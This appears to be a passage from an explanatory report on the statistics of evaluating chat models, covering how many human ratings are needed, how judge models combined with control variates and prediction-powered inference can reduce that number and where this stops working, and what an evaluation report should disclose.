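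Testing only 14 systems on all 500 prompts would take 7,000 ratings, but under the same assumptions the chance of reaching 0.8 would be about 32%. These figures also depend on how much the systems differ. If the standard deviation of their true win rates is five points instead of ten, even the full design has about a 21% chance.

Neither design supports the same claim about a single task. With 25 prompts for a task and the same ten-point spread, even a perfect score would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the human ratings.

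Rating a different random subset of prompts for each system also makes comparisons less precise, because some systems will get prompts on which the baseline is harder to beat. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured this effect on six sets of human-rated machine translations. Using different inputs for two systems raised the variance of the estimated gap between them by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the set.

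The company could avoid this by having customers rate all the systems on the same 100 prompts, but anything unusual about those prompts would then affect the whole ranking. If each system is rated on its own random part of the set, each of the 500 prompts still gets about eight ratings across the 42 systems. The company can use these ratings to estimate how hard the baseline is to beat on each prompt and correct for part of the difference.

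### When only two models matter

A company that only has to choose between two models needs far fewer human ratings. By the margin rule, about 330 prompts are enough to detect a 60% win rate with 90% power, even if one comparison in five is a tie. At the same rate of pay, that costs $264. The result supports a claim about which model customers prefer, but not about whether a judge model would have picked the same one.

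For the price of the full study with its additions, the company could run about 80 such comparisons. The correlation study is therefore worth its cost only if the company will use the automatic score very often, for example to check each weekly version of a model.

### How a judge model can stretch human ratings

A judge model can also make human ratings go further without replacing them. Suppose customers compare models A and B on 500 prompts drawn at random from a pool of 5,000, and the judge compares them on all 5,000. Customers prefer A 57% of the time. The judge prefers A on 61% of the 500 rated prompts but on only 58% of the whole pool. This suggests that the 500 prompts happened to favour A, so the company should lower the 57% somewhat. The corrected estimate is

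H − α(J_rated − J_all)

where H is the human win rate and the two J terms are the judge's win rates on the rated prompts and on the whole pool. With α = 0.6, it is 57 − 0.6 × (61 − 58) = 55.2%. If the judge favours A by a constant amount, that bias appears in both J terms and cancels. More generally, the correction averages out to zero over repeated random draws, however biased the judge is.

Statisticians call J a *control variate*. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied the technique to summaries and answers to questions. They proved that no unbiased estimate from the same human ratings and automatic scores has a lower worst-case variance. The best α is the covariance of the human ratings and automatic scores divided by the variance of the automatic scores. The company has to estimate α from the rated prompts,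 which adds a small bias that quickly becomes negligible with more ratings.

*Prediction-powered inference* is a family of methods based on the same idea. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give formulas for planning such studies. With L rated prompts and U unrated ones, the method multiplies the variance by

1 − ρ² × U/(L + U)

Here ρ is the instance-level correlation between the human and automatic ratings. At best, with a very large pool of unrated prompts, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value. If ρ is 0.6, that fraction is 0.64, and 500 human ratings give the same precision as about 781 (500/0.64) human ratings used alone. With the 4,500 unrated prompts in the example, the equivalent is about 740 ratings, and with only 500 unrated prompts it is about 610. Without any unrated prompts there is no gain, because J_rated and J_all are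 then equal.

The corrected estimate can be valid even with a poor judge, but training the judge on the ratings used for the correction can make it invalid. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the errors then look too small and the confidence intervals become too narrow. The company should therefore tune its judge on separate ratings.

The usual tests can also produce too many false positives when there are few ratings. In simulations by Gao, Sicilia and Shi with 20 rated items, a prediction-powered test at the 5% level found a difference between equally good systems up to 12% of the time. The rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of the difference between the systems on each item, for the human and automatic scores together.

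Most of these methods also assume that the company doesn't use earlier results to decide which pairs of systems to rate next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method for ranking models when it does.

### How many ratings this saves in practice

A correlation (ρ) of 0.6 is optimistic for chat answers. If two systems are evenly matched and there are no ties, ρ is typically about twice the agreement rate, minus 1, so reaching 0.6 takes 80% agreement with a single rater. Lyu and colleagues' best combination of methods agreed with human raters on 69.4% of pairs, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.39 and saves about 15% of the ratings.

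Experiments have found similar savings. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, tested the method on win rates between chat models. They saved up to 12.2% of human ratings with an existing evaluator and up to 24.8% with one they tuned on ratings of other models. At the higher figure, 500 ratings with the method give about the same precision as 665 without it. Chaganty and colleagues saved 7% to 13% with the metrics available in 2018.

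A metric that correlates strongly with human scores at the system level may still save few human ratings. In the English–German translation data that Gao, Sicilia and Shi analysed, one metric had a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.97 with human scores but saved only about 14% of the ratings. The saving depends on how well the metric predicts which of two systems did better on each sentence, and this metric was much worse at that than at ranking the systems overall.

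Disagreement between raters limits how many human ratings even a perfect judge can save. For two evenly matched systems, we earlier assumed a variance of 0.06 between prompts and 0.19 from disagreement between raters. A judge that knew what share of customers would prefer A on each prompt could remove only the 0.06, which is 24% of the total. Its correlation with single ratings would be about 0.49, so no judge could reach 0.6 under this assumption.

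Changing what raters do can raise this limit. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to correct a summary instead of grading its overall quality, the variance from disagreement fell from 1.00 to 0.36 times the variance between summaries. With a perfect metric, each rating could then replace at most nearly four ordinary ratings, up from two. But corrections cost about $0.40 per summary and grades about $0.15, and the amount of correction a summary needs isn't quite the same as its quality.

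The number of human ratings a judge can save is also limited when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, which is common with new models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased correction can then reduce the number of human ratings needed by more than half. A judge that would have answered a question wrongly may well mark a model's correct answer as an error. In the paper's experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

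Dorner and colleagues also show why an uncorrected judge can misrank models even when its agreement rate is high. A judge that agrees with the true scores 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Its ranking of two models is therefore guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores are more than 30 points apart. Real judges usually do better than this worst case, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell how much better.

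These methods would change the cost of the correlation study only slightly. A method that saves 12% of ratings with an unlimited pool of unrated answers would save less here, because each system has only 400. The 4,200 ratings in the cheapest design would be as informative as about 4,650 ratings without the method, and the study would still use 42 systems.

### When a biased score beats a few human ratings

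An uncorrected automatic score can be more accurate than a small human study. Human ratings are unbiased if the raters represent the users, but a small sample of them is noisier than an automatic score on many prompts, and this noise can outweigh the automatic score's bias. If a judge's win rates are typically off by five percentage points, they are about as accurate as 100 human ratings, which have a standard error of five points. A typical error of three points is equivalent to about 280 ratings, and an error of two points to 625.

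In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) studied 1,324 pairs of translation systems. They estimated that BERTScore, a metric that compares a translation with a human one, would pick the worse system in 8.6% of pairs with unlimited test sentences. Human evaluation needed about 600 ratings per system to do as well. For summaries, the best metric tested picked the worse system in 29% of pairs, so the translation result doesn't hold for every task.

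They also conclude that metrics can be more accurate than human ratings for comparing two systems that are close in quality. On a 100-point scale, detecting a one-point difference would take at least 10,000 ratings, even from annotators who never made random errors. BERTScore differed significantly in more than half of the pairs where the human ratings didn't. However, a significant difference in BERTScore can come from the metric's bias, so it doesn't prove that people would notice any difference.

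Suppose customers prefer A 53% of the time. A study with 100 human ratings would put A ahead about 73% of the time. With enough prompts, a judge that underrates A by two percentage points would always put A ahead, but one that underrates A by four points would always put B ahead. To tell which judge it has, the company needs human ratings of these two models or of similar ones from earlier studies.

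Wei and Jia assume that the ratings they used, which came from crowd workers and researchers, are unbiased, but they note that professional linguists can rank translation systems differently. So even if an automatic score predicts crowd workers' opinions more accurately than 600 crowd ratings do, it may still be a poor guide to what experts or customers think.

### Why better estimates can't repair the prompts

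Control variates and prediction-powered inference estimate the result of having people rate every prompt in the pool. In an earlier example, B came out ahead on a set with too many technical prompts, although customers preferred A. If the company draws thousands of prompts with that same mix, these methods will estimate B's lead more precisely, but its customers will still prefer A.

The company might try to fix this by running the judge on its customers' real requests and correcting the result with human ratings from the old set. This works only if the judge makes the same average error on both. If the judge overrates A by two points on the old prompts and by ten points on the real requests, the correction removes two points and leaves an error of eight. Such differences are plausible because a judge's agreement with people can vary widely by task, as it does in the HREF data.

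Reweighting by task can correct part of the problem if the old set contains every task. Otherwise, the company has to have people rate answers to a random sample of the real requests. The corrected estimate then applies to the real requests, and the company may need only a few hundred ratings.

### What a report must disclose

A company that completed the full design and found a correlation of 0.92 could write: "Across 42 chat systems, the judge's ranking on our customers' requests had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with our customers' ranking (95% interval 0.84 to 0.96)." Readers can assess that claim only if the report also gives:

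- the target use, including whose requests it covers, when they sent them, and which requests the company left out
- how the company drew the prompts, and the task mix of both the prompt set and the target use
- the name, version and settings of every system, the reasons for choosing it, and which systems come from the same family
- how the company recruited the raters, the exact question it asked them, and how it counted ties
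- the number of ratings per system and per answer, and how often raters agreed with one another
- the highest correlation that a perfect score could have reached given the noise in the human ratings, a figure that follows Wei and Jia's advice to publish an upper limit for metrics
- the judge model's version and instructions, and whether anyone tuned it on ratings used in the study
- an interval for the correlation that allows for both the choice of systems and the choice of prompts, along with the spread of the systems' win rates
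- separate results for each task and for the close pairs, including how often people showed no clear preference
- for any comparison of two systems, the smallest margin that the study could reliably detect, which Lee recommends giving alongside the win rate
- the human and automatic scores for every system on every task, so that readers can recalculate the result for their own task mix
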